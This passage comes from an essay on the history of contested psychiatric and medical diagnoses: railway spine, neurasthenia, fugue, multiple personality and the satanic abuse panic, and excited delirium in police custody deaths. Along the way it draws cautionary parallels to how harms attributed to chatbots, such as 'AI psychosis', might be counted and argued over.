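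Autopsies could have tested the theory, but Erichsen knew of only one on a passenger who had died from the long-term effects of a collision. He thought they were rare because the patients lived for years and seldom died in hospital. The passenger was a 52-year-old businessman who had gradually lost the use of his legs and died three and a half years after his accident. Lockhart Clarke examined his spinal cord and found that the columns of nerve fibres at the back had wasted away, which Erichsen took as proof of chronic inflammation.

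Clarke, however, noticed a strong resemblance to locomotor ataxy, a disease of the spinal cord that doctors later traced to syphilis. The only autopsy supporting the theory may therefore have been of a man with a different illness.

### What an injured spine was worth in court

Railway companies were liable for accidents caused by their negligence, but a jury could not see a concussed spine and had to rely on doctors. Claimants were winning such cases before Erichsen's lectures. In 1857 the surgeon Frederic Skey described a man who claimed for concussion of the brain and spine after a baggage cart hit him. The man later went snipe shooting and rowed on rough water, but he still received £2,000.

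Erichsen's theory helped plaintiffs because a company's surgeon could not disprove an invisible injury. Grant notes that American courts cited Erichsen's 1866 book extensively. According to Red, many railway surgeons hated the book because they thought its vivid descriptions taught dishonest people which symptoms to fake.

Some claimants cheated. Erichsen himself described a man who could barely walk on crutches for nearly a year, but who was travelling hundreds of miles by rail on business within a month of receiving ample compensation. Another man won heavy damages for a back injury with signs of kidney trouble, but Erichsen later concluded that someone had skilfully mixed albumen, a protein, into the man's urine.

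Honest claimants had a different problem, because doctors disagreed about their injuries. *Medical Evidence in Railway Accidents* (1868), by the Sheffield physician Hall, describes a trial in which two distinguished teachers at the same medical school gave opposite opinions about the injury and how long it would last. Hall said experienced doctors rarely disagreed so completely at the bedside. He suspected that the plaintiff's doctors believed what the patient told them, while the company's doctors looked for signs they could observe themselves.

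In modern terms, railway spine was a diagnosis with poor reliability, and the lawsuits made it less reliable. Hall's remedy was to have both sides examine the patient together, and he found that most cases without fraud or exaggeration then settled promptly.

The quarrel was fiercer in the United States, where many railway surgeons belonged to professional associations. *Railway Spine*, an 1894 editorial in a Texas medical journal, called it plausible that one of these associations existed to destroy belief in the diagnosis, because its members worked for corporations that lost money when courts accepted it. The railway surgeons also kept the records behind the statistics. In *A Review of Dr. Wallace and the Railway Surgeons, on Spinal Concussions* (1894), R. M. Swearingen, a Texas doctor, wrote that he expected to find railway spine patients listed in those records under "traumatic psychosis"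 or "hypochondriasis". Lawsuits against chatbot companies could distort the evidence on AI-associated delusions in the same way if the companies or the plaintiffs control the records.

Litigation could also affect the illness. Erichsen described some passengers with what he called hysteria, who wept easily, could not work and flinched before a doctor had touched them. They never improved until the trial was over, and many broke down in the witness box. They usually recovered quickly afterwards, which made them look like frauds. Erichsen thought this suspicion was often unfair, because worrying about a lawsuit could keep an honest person ill.

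### Page's reply

The most influential opponent of the spinal theory was Herbert Page, who became surgeon to two large railway companies after 1876. Davidson's *Herbert William Page and the railway spine controversy* describes him as a gifted expert witness for the companies. In his 1883 book, Page analysed 234 cases and argued that accidents very rarely damaged the spinal cord if the bones of the spine were intact. Passengers might have painful back sprains, but he thought fright caused the wider illness, which he called general nervous shock. He added that patients worried about the injury's consequences and whether they would receive enough compensation.

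One of Page's examples was a railway employee who collapsed after a train had apparently run over his foot, though the wheel had only taken off the heel of his boot. The case is good evidence that fear can make an uninjured man collapse within minutes, but not that it can cause years of illness.

Page also had an obvious interest in his conclusion, because a frightened passenger who was likely to recover received less in damages than one with a permanently diseased spinal cord.

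Other evidence for his view did not depend on the companies. In 1875 Erichsen had written that terror probably explained his hysterical patients' symptoms. In thirty years of hospital practice he could hardly recall one such case after an ordinary accident, but he had seen many after railway collisions, which gave passengers no warning and no chance to save themselves. By then the two surgeons agreed that fright could make passengers ill, but they disagreed about the other patients, who Erichsen thought had a diseased spinal cord.

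In *Possible Cerebral Origin of the Symptoms Usually Classed Under "Railway Spine"* (1883), a Boston doctor named Walton reported on a fireman who had fallen from his engine and was not claiming damages. The man's left side was weak and numb, and the numbness stopped exactly at the midline of his body. He had also partly lost sight, hearing, smell and taste on that side, which an injury to the spinal cord could not explain. Walton diagnosed hysteria as the French neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot understood it, a disturbance in how the brain worked with no damage that anyone could find.

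In one test, Walton held a magnet near the patient and the symptoms disappeared for a time, presumably because the man expected something to happen. Walton knew that many doctors explained it this way, and replied that either way the symptoms could not come from damaged tissue.

In 1895 the American neurologist Francis Dercum published autopsies of two people who had suffered from railway spine for years. He examined their brains and spinal cords under a microscope and found no clear abnormality. Two autopsies could not rule out an invisible molecular change, but Erichsen had also predicted chronic inflammation, which a microscope should have revealed.

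### Traumatic neurosis and hysteria

*Railway Injuries*, an 1892 review of Page's second book on the subject, reports that his view had won general acceptance in Britain and abroad. Doctors were slower to agree on a new name. In *A Case of Railway Spine* (1893), Smith, a Texas pathologist, listed four names for the same condition: traumatic hysteria, railway spine, chronic spinal concussion and traumatic neurasthenia. Another common term was traumatic neurosis. *Traumatic Neuroses*, a reply to Swearingen, treats railway spine as a narrow version of that term, because the condition could follow any kind of accident.

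The change of name did not settle what caused the illness. "Neurosis" then meant a disorder of the nervous system, and the German neurologist Hermann Oppenheim still believed that accidents physically damaged the spine or brain. *The Derailment of Railway Spine* traces how "neurosis" came to mean a purely psychological disorder in the twentieth century and criticises this change in meaning.

Doctors had the same argument during the First World War, when some thought exploding shells caused tiny injuries in soldiers' brains. The psychological explanation gained ground after doctors found the same symptoms in men who had never been near an explosion.

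The closest modern diagnosis for many of the passengers is PTSD. Davidson points out that it closely resembles Page's list of symptoms, which includes poor sleep, a tendency to startle, avoidance of noise and hopelessness about the future. PTSD does not explain Mr. J.'s clenched fingers and strange walk. A neurologist today might diagnose these as functional neurological disorder, in which a person loses normal control of movement or sensation although the nerves are undamaged.

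In 1894 Erichsen wrote a letter to Swearingen, published as *Railroad Spine*, in which he accepted that doctors now called his concussion of the spine "traumatic neurasthenia". He said that only the name had changed, not the illness or its symptoms. This was too generous to his theory, which attributed the illness to an inflamed spinal cord, but he was right that the patients had not changed.

### Beard's nervous exhaustion

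Neurasthenia began as a separate idea. Beard introduced it in 1869 and believed he had invented the word, which he formed from the Greek for a lack of nerve strength. In an 1874 letter, *Neurasthenia and Its Treatment*, he admitted he had since found it in a medical dictionary from 1860, but he thought nobody before him had used it for a definite condition.

Beard's version was not very definite either. It included anxiety, fatigue, headaches, insomnia, pain and irritability. He tried to distinguish it from anaemia and did not mean to include all hysterical symptoms, but he wrote that it covered a "vast array of phenomena". *A Practical Treatise on Nervous Exhaustion*, an 1894 review of his main book, quotes a preface in which he claimed that doctors and the public had long known the condition vaguely by such names as general debility, nervous prostration and spinal weakness.

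Beard attributed neurasthenia to modern life. In 1881 he listed steam power, the telegraph and the periodical press among its causes. He also blamed street noise, the hurry of daily life and, in women, the strain of reading newspapers, according to *Validation of subjective complaints*, a German article on how doctors assess fatigue.

Beard's claim was much harder to test than Erichsen's theory. A collision happens on a particular day to particular people, so a doctor can compare them with passengers on other trains. But almost everyone in New York lived with steam engines and newspapers, and some people are tired and sleepless in any society. Researchers would have needed to know how common these complaints were before the telegraph, or in places without it, and nobody had counted. Chatbots raise a similar problem, although each conversation can leave a dated record.

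Doctors could also keep adding symptoms, because Beard gave them no firm rule for excluding a patient. The German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin based neurasthenia on an "irritable weakness" of the nervous system, but according to *The evolution of the concept of neuroses in Emil Kraepelin's textbooks*, he also included obsessive thoughts and agoraphobia, a fear of open or public places. Other doctors diagnosed "neurasthenia gastrica" in patients whose main complaints were digestive (Lillestøl, 2018, *'Neurasthenia gastrica' revisited*). Doctors could diagnose traumatic neurasthenia after an accident.

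By the end of the nineteenth century, doctors could diagnose neurasthenia in an exhausted clerk, a woman afraid to cross a square, a man with indigestion or a survivor of a train crash. These patients needed different treatment, but the diagnosis did little to distinguish them.

### Neurasthenia in China and Kleinman's study

American doctors had largely stopped diagnosing neurasthenia by the 1940s, partly because the diagnosis was so imprecise, according to *Commercialising everyday distress*, a history of neurasthenia in Hong Kong. The American Psychiatric Association left it out of the DSM in 1980. The WHO kept it longer, in the ICD-10, but dropped it as a separate diagnosis in the ICD-11.

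Neurasthenia remained common in Asia. *The Excitations and Suppressions of the Times*, a study of Chinese medicine, explains that the diagnosis reached China in the 1920s and 1930s, and that Chinese doctors kept using such older categories because the DSM's did not arrive until the 1980s. The Taiwanese psychiatrist Tsung-Yi Lin estimated that perhaps half the world's population was using the term in the 1970s and 1980s.

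The supposed cause of neurasthenia changed as the diagnosis spread. Beard blamed the machines and hurry of modern America, but in China the diagnosis became a way for people who had worked hard for the nation to express their suffering. If the same symptoms could fit either explanation, they were not evidence for Beard's.

Around 1980 Arthur Kleinman, an American psychiatrist and anthropologist, studied 100 patients diagnosed with neurasthenia at a clinic in Hunan. Most met the DSM criteria for major depression. The simplest interpretation is that Chinese doctors were calling depression by an old name, while patients described it through headaches, tiredness and poor sleep.

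The result is a little less decisive than it looks, because the criteria for major depression also include tiredness, poor sleep and trouble concentrating, so the two diagnoses were bound to overlap. But major depression also requires low mood or loss of interest, which excludes people who are only tired. The study is therefore still strong evidence that neurasthenia was not a distinct condition in these patients.

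Kleinman regarded neurasthenia in China as a culturally shaped way of experiencing and expressing distress, not simply as a mistaken diagnosis. Such a label can be useful to patients who want help without the shame of a mental illness, even if researchers learn little from it.

### A wrong cause and a missing boundary

Page and his successors could correct the theory of railway spine because doctors knew fairly clearly who the patients were. The patients had fallen ill after an accident, without an injury that explained their symptoms. Researchers could look for damage in the spinal cord, or check whether people who were not suing had the same symptoms. When the evidence no longer supported spinal inflammation, doctors explained the illness differently but still recognised the patients.

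Neurasthenia offered no such starting point. If a patient had never used a telegraph, Beard could blame newspapers or street noise, and if the main problem was indigestion, a doctor could add a subtype. Better research on the causes could not have saved the diagnosis, because the patients did not all have the same illness. Doctors first had to separate them into groups, and the diagnoses that replaced neurasthenia, such as depression and the anxiety disorders, were attempts to do so.

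## Multiple personality and the satanic abuse scare

Monomania and neurasthenia both spread quickly, lasted for some decades and then faded. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking asked why some mental illnesses follow this pattern. He called them transient mental illnesses, meaning that they exist only at certain times and places, not that patients recover quickly. One of his main examples was multiple personality, in which one person seems to have several identities that take turns controlling their behaviour. American therapists diagnosed it in large numbers in the 1980s. Many of their patients also came to remember abuse by satanic cults, and the public alarm over those cults is now a standard example of a moral panic.

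### The mad travellers of Bordeaux

Hacking developed his theory in *Mad Travellers* (1998), a book about a small French epidemic. Mikkel Borch-Jacobsen's 1999 review in the London Review of Books retells the story. In 1886 Philippe Tissié met Jean-Albert Dadas, an exhausted man who could not stop crying, in a Bordeaux hospital. Dadas worked for a gas equipment company, but every so often an urge to travel overcame him. He would leave his job and family and walk up to 70 kilometres a day until the police arrested him as a vagrant. He had reached Algiers, Moscow and Constantinople, and remembered little of these journeys until Tissié hypnotised him.

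Tissié published the case in 1887 with a diagnosis of hysteria. Charcot soon presented a second wandering patient in Paris and diagnosed a hidden form of epilepsy. Many more reports followed, and doctors called the condition fugue, from the French for running away. By 1909, when French specialists discussed fugue at a congress in Nantes, they had divided the patients among other diagnoses.

Hacking argued that a transient illness needs four conditions. It must fit into medical classification, as fugue did between hysteria and epilepsy, both of which fascinated neurologists at the time. It must reflect a cultural tension between something people admire and something they fear. Fugue resembled both tourism, which was newly popular, and vagrancy. The behaviour must be visible, and fugue was noticed because French police routinely checked travellers' papers. The illness must also offer some release,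 as Dadas's journeys freed him from a dull life in Bordeaux.

Visibility is the easiest condition to test. English-speaking countries had no such identity checks, and Hacking thought this was one reason why fugue never caught on there. Cultural tension is a much looser condition, because a historian can nearly always find some admired activity that resembles an illness. Borch-Jacobsen admitted that this condition might seem arbitrary but defended the idea behind it. He also suggested a fifth condition, that the patient has an explanation that frees them from blame, which a medical diagnosis provides.

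Hacking concluded that fugue was not a real mental illness, because experts no longer agree that it exists. Borch-Jacobsen replied that Dadas's walks and trances were real even if Tissié's expectations had shaped some of them. A reader in Manchester then wrote to the magazine that she had seen several patients in fugue states. The DSM still covers such patients, but only through a specifier, a note added to the diagnosis of dissociative amnesia (a loss of personal memories that ordinary forgetting cannot explain). Hacking's conditions are therefore better at explaining why a diagnosis spreads than at showing whether anyone has the illness.

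### The looping effect

Hacking also described how a diagnosis can change the people who receive it, which does not happen when a doctor names a bacterium. In *Making Up People*, a 2006 essay in the London Review of Books, he calls these people moving targets. In what he called the looping effect, researchers define a class of people, those people learn about the definition and begin to see themselves and behave differently, and the researchers then have to revise the definition.

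Hacking watched this happen with multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it in patients who resembled some largely forgotten cases from a century earlier. At first the patients had the symptoms their doctors expected, including two or three personalities each. Their symptoms then became more bizarre, and within a decade the average patient had 17 personalities. Psychiatrists added this to the standard description, and therapists tried to draw out more and more of these "alters". Television hosts such as Oprah Winfrey took up the subject. Hacking wrote in 1986 that there could never be "split" bars for people with the diagnosis, as there were gay bars, but he visited one in 1991.

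Hacking separated two claims. The first is that nobody had multiple personalities in 1955 but many people did in 1985. Believers in the diagnosis reject this because they think doctors in 1955 missed the patients, and sceptics reject it because they think there were no real cases in 1985 either. The second is that in 1985, but not in 1955, multiple personality was a way to experience oneself and to deal with friends and employers. Hacking accepted both claims, but he thought arguments over the first were pointless and that both sides could agree on the second.

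Hacking gave up on the first claim too easily. A therapist has to decide whether to look for hidden personalities, and the right decision depends on whether they exist. Hacking himself compared multiple personality with autism. He thought high-functioning autism also became a way of living only after doctors had named autism, but he was sure that such people had existed before. A looping effect can change a real condition as well as an invented one, so evidence of a loop does not prove that doctors invented the illness.

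### Sybil and the rise in cases

Doctors had described people with more than one personality long before the 1970s. Russ Dewey's online psychology textbook cites a 1944 review that found 76 cases in English. The early patients were usually less disturbed than the later ones, and their doctors did not routinely blame child abuse. This was still true of the woman described in *The Three Faces of Eve* (1957).

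The pattern changed after 1973, when Flora Rheta Schreiber published *Sybil*, a bestseller about a woman with sixteen personalities and a horrifying childhood. Debbie Nathan later went through Schreiber's papers and argued that the book had misrepresented the life, diagnosis and treatment of the real patient, Shirley Mason, according to Psychiatric Times' *Sybil Exposed* (2012). One unreliable case doesn't discredit all the others, but *Sybil* had shown thousands of readers, including therapists and future patients, what the illness was supposed to look like.

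In 1980 the DSM-III made multiple personality a separate diagnosis. Until then, psychiatrists had known of only about 200 cases worldwide, according to *Multiple Personality Disorder*, a sceptical article that a blog reposted in 2016. A reviewer quoted on the London Review of Books' *Ian Hacking* page remembered a 1970s textbook that gave a rate of one person in a million.

Researchers then found patients easily. One team described 100 in 1986, and another described 236 in 1989. Some therapists claimed that thousands of Americans had the disorder, and a few claimed that a tenth of the population did. Hacking recalls that 5 per cent was one of the "basic facts" that professionals passed on.

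The rise in cases does not show whether therapists were finding patients or producing them. If the condition exists, 200 was certainly too low a count, because few doctors before 1980 were looking for it. The larger studies are also evidence against the idea that a few enthusiasts made every diagnosis, since the 236 patients came from 203 clinicians. But better detection does not easily explain why the number of personalities per patient also rose, because a doctor who saw a patient every week for years in the 1950s is unlikely to have missed fourteen of them.

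### Hypnosis and recovered memories

Believers in the diagnosis thought that severe childhood abuse, usually sexual, caused multiple personality. The child supposedly survived by splitting off the experience, and the split-off parts became separate identities. Many patients remembered no abuse when they entered therapy. Their therapists explained this by repression, the psychoanalytic idea that the mind can block painful memories without the person knowing.

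Therapists therefore tried to recover the memories with methods such as hypnosis, drugs, dream analysis, guided imagery and instructing the patient to remember (Radcliffe and Patihis, 2025). None of these methods can distinguish an old memory from a new one. If a patient pictures a scene because a trusted therapist suggested it, the patient may later remember the picture vividly and forget where it came from. The theory was also hard to refute, because a therapist could take a memory of abuse as confirmation and the lack of one as amnesia.

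Radcliffe and Patihis cite a survey of 2,326 Americans, about 5 per cent of whom had recovered memories of childhood abuse in therapy. People whose therapists had discussed the possibility of repressed memories were twenty times more likely to recover such memories. Sixteen of the people with recovered memories came to believe they had multiple personalities. The survey could not check whether the abuse had happened, and therapists may have raised the subject mainly with patients who already seemed traumatised. Still, a twentyfold difference is a strong reason to suspect that suggestion by therapists played a part.

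Some former patients sued their therapists, and Psych Web, a psychology website hostile to the diagnosis, describes several multi-million-dollar lawsuits. Coons and Chu, who defend the diagnosis, accept in a letter to a psychiatric journal, *Dr. Coons and Dr. Chu Reply*, that litigation over therapy closed a few specialist hospital units, though they blame lower insurance payments for other closures.

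Lawsuits over memories are difficult because usually nobody recorded the therapy. Radcliffe and Patihis report a recent Italian case in which recordings did exist, so memory experts could identify the techniques that had produced false memories of sexual abuse. The court found the therapist guilty of unintentionally causing serious psychological injury.

In 1994 the DSM-IV renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder. Hacking thought this was more than a change of name. Doctors no longer expected patients to arrive with several distinct personalities, and patients had stopped presenting that way.

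### The case for dissociative identity disorder

Psychiatrists continued to disagree about the diagnosis after it was renamed. In 1999 the psychiatrist Harrison Pope and his colleagues published a survey answered by 301 of the 367 American psychiatrists who received it. According to MDedge's *Dissociative identity disorder*, 35 per cent wanted the diagnosis in the DSM without reservations, 43 per cent were sceptical and 15 per cent wanted to leave it out. Only about a quarter thought there was strong evidence for its validity. Psychiatrists with a psychoanalytic outlook were more likely to accept it without reservations (46 per cent) than those with a biological outlook (28 per cent).

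Coons and Chu, who had advised on these disorders for the DSM-IV, objected that the survey had no control questions. This is a good point, because nobody knows how many of the same psychiatrists would have accepted other diagnoses without reservations. Their complaint that the sample had too many older men is weaker, since Pope's team found no significant link between acceptance and either age or gender. They also cited another survey in which 80 per cent of respondents believed in the disorder, but fewer than a third of those approached had replied.

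Coons and Chu pointed out that Pope and a co-author were advisers to the False Memory Syndrome Foundation, which campaigned against recovered-memory therapy. But Coons and Chu had their own stake in the diagnosis. Reports of such patients going back to 1791 are a better reason to take the defenders seriously, because neither *Sybil* nor television could have influenced the early ones.

Piper and Merskey set out the critics' case in *The persistence of folly* (2004). They found no proof that childhood trauma causes the disorder, and concluded that clinicians cannot diagnose it reliably and that some therapists had plainly created cases. They also noted that doctors almost never reported it in children, although it is supposed to begin in childhood. The psychiatrist Colin Ross replied in *Errors of Logic and Scholarship Concerning Dissociative Identity Disorder* (2009) that their papers contained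 several errors.

The lack of child patients is a serious problem for the trauma theory. *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* (Bachrach and Huntjens, 2025) reports that most patients say their first symptoms appeared between the ages of five and eight. But nobody has followed people from childhood to check this. The evidence for an early start therefore consists largely of adults' memories, and the two sides dispute how reliable those memories are.

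Defenders also cite laboratory studies. *Fact or Factitious* (2012) compared the brain and body responses of patients with those of people asked to act as if they had the disorder, who did not reproduce the patients' responses. This is good evidence that the patients were not simply pretending, but it does not show that trauma made them ill. A person who sincerely believed she had several identities because a therapist had convinced her would not be pretending either.

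Other experiments are harder to explain with the trauma theory. Patients often report that one identity cannot remember what another has done. Over the past twenty years, researchers have repeatedly tested this with objective memory tasks and found that knowledge passes between identities, even when it concerns trauma. Bachrach and Huntjens suggest that patients' memory is intact, but that they believe they cannot remember or fear what will happen if they do. Their distress would then be real even though their identities shared the same memories.

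The two sides have moved closer together, and both now accept that inherited traits, family problems and bad childhood experiences may contribute. Critics who emphasise suggestion agree that many patients did suffer trauma, but they do not treat it as the direct cause.

The looping effect is still visible in individual patients. Pietkiewicz, Bańbura-Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting False-Positive and Imitated Dissociative Identity Disorder*, studied six women whose earlier diagnosis was wrong. The women had identified with the diagnosis, and learning about it had changed the symptoms they showed. When the assessors ruled it out, the women were disappointed or angry. Six cases cannot show how common this is, but they show that careful assessors reject some diagnoses.

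Dissociative identity disorder remains in both the DSM and the ICD. The DSM-5 estimates that 1.5 per cent of American adults have it in a given year, which is 15,000 times the rate in the 1970s textbook. It is less certain that the diagnosis is useful for treatment. The older kind of therapy, which works through the trauma in phases, has produced only small improvements in dissociative symptoms. Therapies borrowed from other disorders look more promising. After treatment, none of the five patients in one trial still met the criteria, and in another trial six of eight no longer did. These trials were tiny and had no comparison group, but Bachrach and Huntjens raise the possibility that if such treatments work, doctors may not need a separate category to help these patients.

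### Satanic cults in the consulting room

Some recovered memories were much stranger than incest. In *Michelle Remembers* (1980), the psychiatrist Lawrence Pazder and his patient Michelle Smith described satanic abuse that she had recalled in therapy. Hundreds of people later reported similar childhoods involving human sacrifice, cannibalism and cults that had existed for generations. Young children also described rituals at day-care centres, most famously in the McMartin preschool case in California.

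*Investigator's Guide to Allegations of "Ritual" Child Abuse* (1992), by Kenneth Lanning, an FBI specialist in the sexual abuse of children, describes how the adults' stories usually developed. A woman with an eating disorder, an addiction or a failed relationship entered therapy during a crisis. The therapist often hypnotised her and diagnosed multiple personality. Gradually she remembered that parents, clergy and police officers had abused her in ceremonies. Some women said they had borne babies for sacrifice.

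The stories also spread among professionals. A grand jury that consulted Lanning recorded his view that waves of allegations often followed conferences where therapists and social workers had heard a "survivor" speak (*Makeup of the Study*). Esquirol had suspected a similar effect when homicidal urges multiplied after the Cornier trial. Lanning also describes a woman who claimed to be a deaf-mute girl of 15 who had escaped from a cult. Experts on satanism confirmed her account, but she was 27, could hear and speak, and, while in mental hospitals, had read the same books as the experts.

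*Characteristics and Sources of Allegations of Ritualistic Child Abuse* (1994), a study by Goodman, Qin and colleagues for the federal government, found a clear link between the stories and the diagnosis. In 68 per cent of the 43 cases they classified as involving repressed memories, the patient had a diagnosis of multiple personality. The researchers deliberately included many psychiatrists who specialised in dissociative disorders, so this figure is probably higher than in therapy generally.

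### The search for the cults

Lanning believed the first stories he heard, in 1983 and 1984, but began to doubt them as the numbers grew. By 1992 hundreds of people were accusing thousands of offenders of abusing or murdering tens of thousands of victims, but investigators had found no bodies, even where alleged victims told them to dig. Believers replied that the cults had used portable ovens, hidden the bodies beneath legitimate graves or eaten them. Lanning pointed out that a bloody murder leaves traces even if the body disappears.

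Lanning also thought that a conspiracy of this size could not have stayed secret, because members would have quarrelled, boasted or informed on one another to escape prison. Believers regarded the similarity of the stories as their best evidence, but he compared the stories to accounts of alien abduction, which are also alike.

Goodman and colleagues looked for evidence more systematically by writing to more than 19,000 psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers, of whom 6,910 sent valid replies. About 31 per cent of respondents said they had encountered at least one case of ritual or religion-related abuse. Most of these clinicians reported only one or two, but about 1.4 per cent of them, roughly thirty people, each claimed more than a hundred. A small group of clinicians accounted for most of the reports.

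The researchers then asked for details of individual cases. A third of the adult ritual cases included claims of acts such as cannibalism, and 28 per cent included claims of breeding babies for sacrifice. The evidence was very weak. Clinicians mentioned scars without knowing who had made them, or cited what the patient had said under hypnosis. Nobody produced hard evidence of a cult that had abused children over generations. Deseret News reported that Goodman's team had found no evidence of large cults in its nationwide search (*Study finds little proof of satanic abuse*, 1994).

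Only about a third of the clinicians replied, so the study could not show how common such cases were. The low response rate matters less for the main finding, because clinicians with striking cases had more reason to reply, and anyone with proof of a cult could have presented it. The researchers also surveyed prosecutors, police and social services, who described 412 ritual cases. The physical evidence was mostly objects such as satanic books and symbols, which do not prove that a cult existed.

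The therapists nevertheless overwhelmingly believed their patients. In the cases that Goodman's team examined for repressed memories, therapists were more likely to accept a story's ritual elements if it had more bizarre features, but the amount of evidence for those elements made no difference.

Some of the abuse did happen. Goodman and colleagues found a few individuals and pairs who had abused children with satanic trappings, and Lanning thought that most people who reported ritual abuse had suffered some kind of abuse or trauma. Goodman and colleagues also found much stronger evidence of abuse connected with ordinary religion, including parents refusing medical care for a sick child, exorcisms, and sexual abuse by clergy.

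### Moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen set out the theory of moral panic in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of Britain's reaction to fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, at seaside towns in the 1960s. Newspapers exaggerated the fights, politicians and magistrates demanded action, and the young people became "folk devils", symbols of what was wrong with society. A moral panic is public alarm out of proportion to the harm a group or practice does. In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed five signs for recognising one.

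The first is concern, which researchers can measure through news coverage, new laws or campaigns. It was plain in the satanic abuse scare, when police attended seminars on how to spot satanic crime, therapists held conferences on ritual abuse, and several states increased the penalties for it.

The second sign is hostility towards the supposed offenders. Unlike Cohen's mods and rockers, the cults apparently did not exist. The hostility fell on the people whom children and patients accused, such as day-care workers and parents. A few believers also accused Lanning of being a satanist who had infiltrated the FBI.

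Goode and Ben-Yehuda also look for consensus, meaning fairly wide agreement, in at least some part of society, that the threat is serious. Most of the therapists and officials in the Goodman study believed the allegations they reported. But the FBI's specialist did not, and by the early 1990s some courts and many academic psychologists were sceptical. So there was a consensus among people who worked with alleged victims, but not across the country.

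Disproportion between fear and threat is central to the theory. Lanning calculated that, if the stories were true, satanists were killing more than twice as many Americans each year as the roughly 23,000 killed by all other murderers combined. Believers often said the victims were missing children and spoke of 50,000 abductions a year. The best estimate was that strangers abducted and murdered between 43 and 147 children a year.

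The last sign is volatility, meaning that the alarm rises and falls quickly. The scare spread in the early 1980s and faded in the later 1990s. It lasted longer than the alarm over Cohen's seaside fights, which the press lost interest in within a few years, but it was still brief for a threat that had supposedly existed for generations. The new laws remained after the alarm faded.

### Can anyone measure disproportion?

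Critics of the theory object that nobody can call a reaction disproportionate without knowing the size of the harm. The British sociologist P. A. J. Waddington argued this in 1986 about a study of public alarm over mugging. The satanic abuse scare was at first hard to judge for the same reason. ICSA's *Ritual Child Abuse* points out that no agency collected reports of ritual abuse and that nobody was legally required to make them.

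Goode and Ben-Yehuda answered that researchers can sometimes recognise disproportion without an exact count. They can check whether campaigners have exaggerated or invented figures, or whether a problem receives far more attention than another that does at least as much damage. The satanic abuse scare was disproportionate by both tests. Its murder figures were impossible, and Goodman and colleagues observed that legislators were passing laws against satanic abuse while existing laws protected parents who denied their children life-saving treatment for religious reasons.

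This answer works well when the alleged harm would leave traces, as tens of thousands of murders would. It works less well when the harm leaves none, or when doctors have only begun to count cases. The harms attributed to chatbots are in the second group, so anyone who calls the alarm over them a moral panic needs figures as much as the people raising the alarm do.

Applying the label too broadly can also do damage. Goodman and colleagues feared that the extreme allegations would make people disbelieve real victims of sexual abuse. Lanning had seen this happen in criminal cases. He was angry that some men who had molested children were going free because prosecutors could not prove they were also devil worshippers.

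## Excited delirium and deaths in police custody

American police officers, paramedics and medical examiners used the name "excited delirium" for a state of extreme agitation that could supposedly kill without warning. It never entered the DSM or the ICD, so no committee tested it as a new category, but it still appeared on death certificates, in police training and in court. Unlike homicidal monomania, which had served as a defence for people accused of murder, excited delirium mostly protected officers after someone died in their custody.

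### Seven deaths in Miami

Delirium itself is a recognised condition, a disturbance of attention and awareness that develops quickly. Doctors treat it by looking for the cause, such as an infection, low blood sugar or withdrawal from alcohol. Some patients are drowsy and others are agitated.

In 1985 the forensic pathologist Charles Wetli and the psychiatrist David Fishbain used the term "excited delirium" for agitated delirium in cocaine users. *Cocaine-induced psychosis and sudden death in recreational cocaine users* described seven people who became intensely paranoid and then violent after taking the drug. Many were also overheated and unexpectedly strong. Police or hospital staff restrained all seven, and they suddenly stopped breathing, usually within an hour. Five died in police custody. On average, the seven had about a tenth as much cocaine in their blood as doctors see in fatal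 overdoses, and the autopsies found no physical cause of death.

Wetli and Fishbain blamed cocaine, and sensibly advised police to take such people straight to hospital. But with so little cocaine in the blood, restraint was an obvious alternative explanation, and they barely discussed it. In *"Excited Delirium" and Deaths in Police Custody*, da Silva Bhatia, Heisler and colleagues (2022) reviewed the case descriptions. Four of the seven people had lain face down with their wrists and ankles tied together. Police had hit another man twice on the head with a heavy flashlight, then left him face down in handcuffs. Seven case reports could not separate the effect of the drug from that of the restraint.

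da Silva Bhatia and colleagues wrote for Physicians for Human Rights, an advocacy group, and one of them was a lawyer who had represented families in such cases. Their history relies heavily on depositions and newspaper archives that she had collected, but much of it is easy to check against published papers.

### Murders mistaken for cocaine deaths

As Miami's deputy chief medical examiner, Wetli also dealt with a series of deaths among Black women. The bodies of 12 women turned up in one part of the city from September 1986 to November 1988. Investigators presumed they were sex workers, and almost all had a little cocaine in their blood. Wetli and his colleagues classified most of the deaths as accidents. He told the press that autopsies had conclusively ruled out murder and suggested that cocaine combined with sex had killed the women. He also speculated that a blood type more common in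 Black people might make cocaine lethal.

In December 1988 a 14-year-old girl, Antoinette Burns, died in similar circumstances. Wetli thought the cause was the same, and her family argued with the authorities for weeks until a laboratory test found no cocaine in her body. Police took their suspicions to Wetli's superior, Joseph Davis, who reopened the files. In May 1989 Davis concluded that all 19 deaths found by then were homicides. Only nine of the bodies were fresh enough to show clear signs, and seven of those had evidence of pressure on the neck. Police came to suspect a convicted rapist, Charles Henry Williams, of up to 32 killings. Prosecutors charged him with one, but he died before the trial.

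Wetli's mistake about the women does not prove that he was wrong about the men who died under restraint, but he reasoned the same way in both cases. When he found a little cocaine and no injury that he recognised, he blamed an unproven effect of the drug. His theory about the women required cocaine, so a negative test could show it was wrong, whereas later versions of excited delirium did not require any particular drug.

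Wetli still believed in 1990 that sex and cocaine had killed some of the women. He also said that 70 per cent of people who died of cocaine delirium were Black men, although most users were white, and thought the reason might be genetic. *Fatal excited delirium following cocaine use*, a later study he co-wrote with Ruttenber, Lawler-Heavner and others, compared 58 such deaths in the Miami area with 125 ordinary cocaine overdoses. The first group were more often Black, male and in police custody.

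That comparison could not show who was most at risk, because medical examiners had decided which deaths went in which group. If they tended to diagnose excited delirium when a man died after a struggle with police, custody would look like a risk factor regardless of what had killed him. But the people diagnosed with excited delirium were also more likely to have overheated and to have died in summer, which suggests that some were dangerously ill before anyone restrained them.

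### A circular definition

In 2005 the pathologist Vincent Di Maio and his wife Theresa, a psychiatric nurse, published the book *Excited Delirium Syndrome*. They defined the syndrome as a sudden death, unexplained by autopsy, during or after an episode of excited delirium.

The syndrome was always fatal under that definition, and a pathologist diagnosed it when an autopsy found no cause of death. Suffocation under restraint also often leaves no distinctive sign at autopsy, so a man who suffocated beneath several officers could meet the definition. The pathologist would record excited delirium, and the next researcher could cite the case as evidence that excited delirium kills. Doctors would make the same mistake if they defined "AI psychosis" as any psychosis that followed chatbot use without another known cause, and then counted those patients as proof that chatbots cause psychosis.

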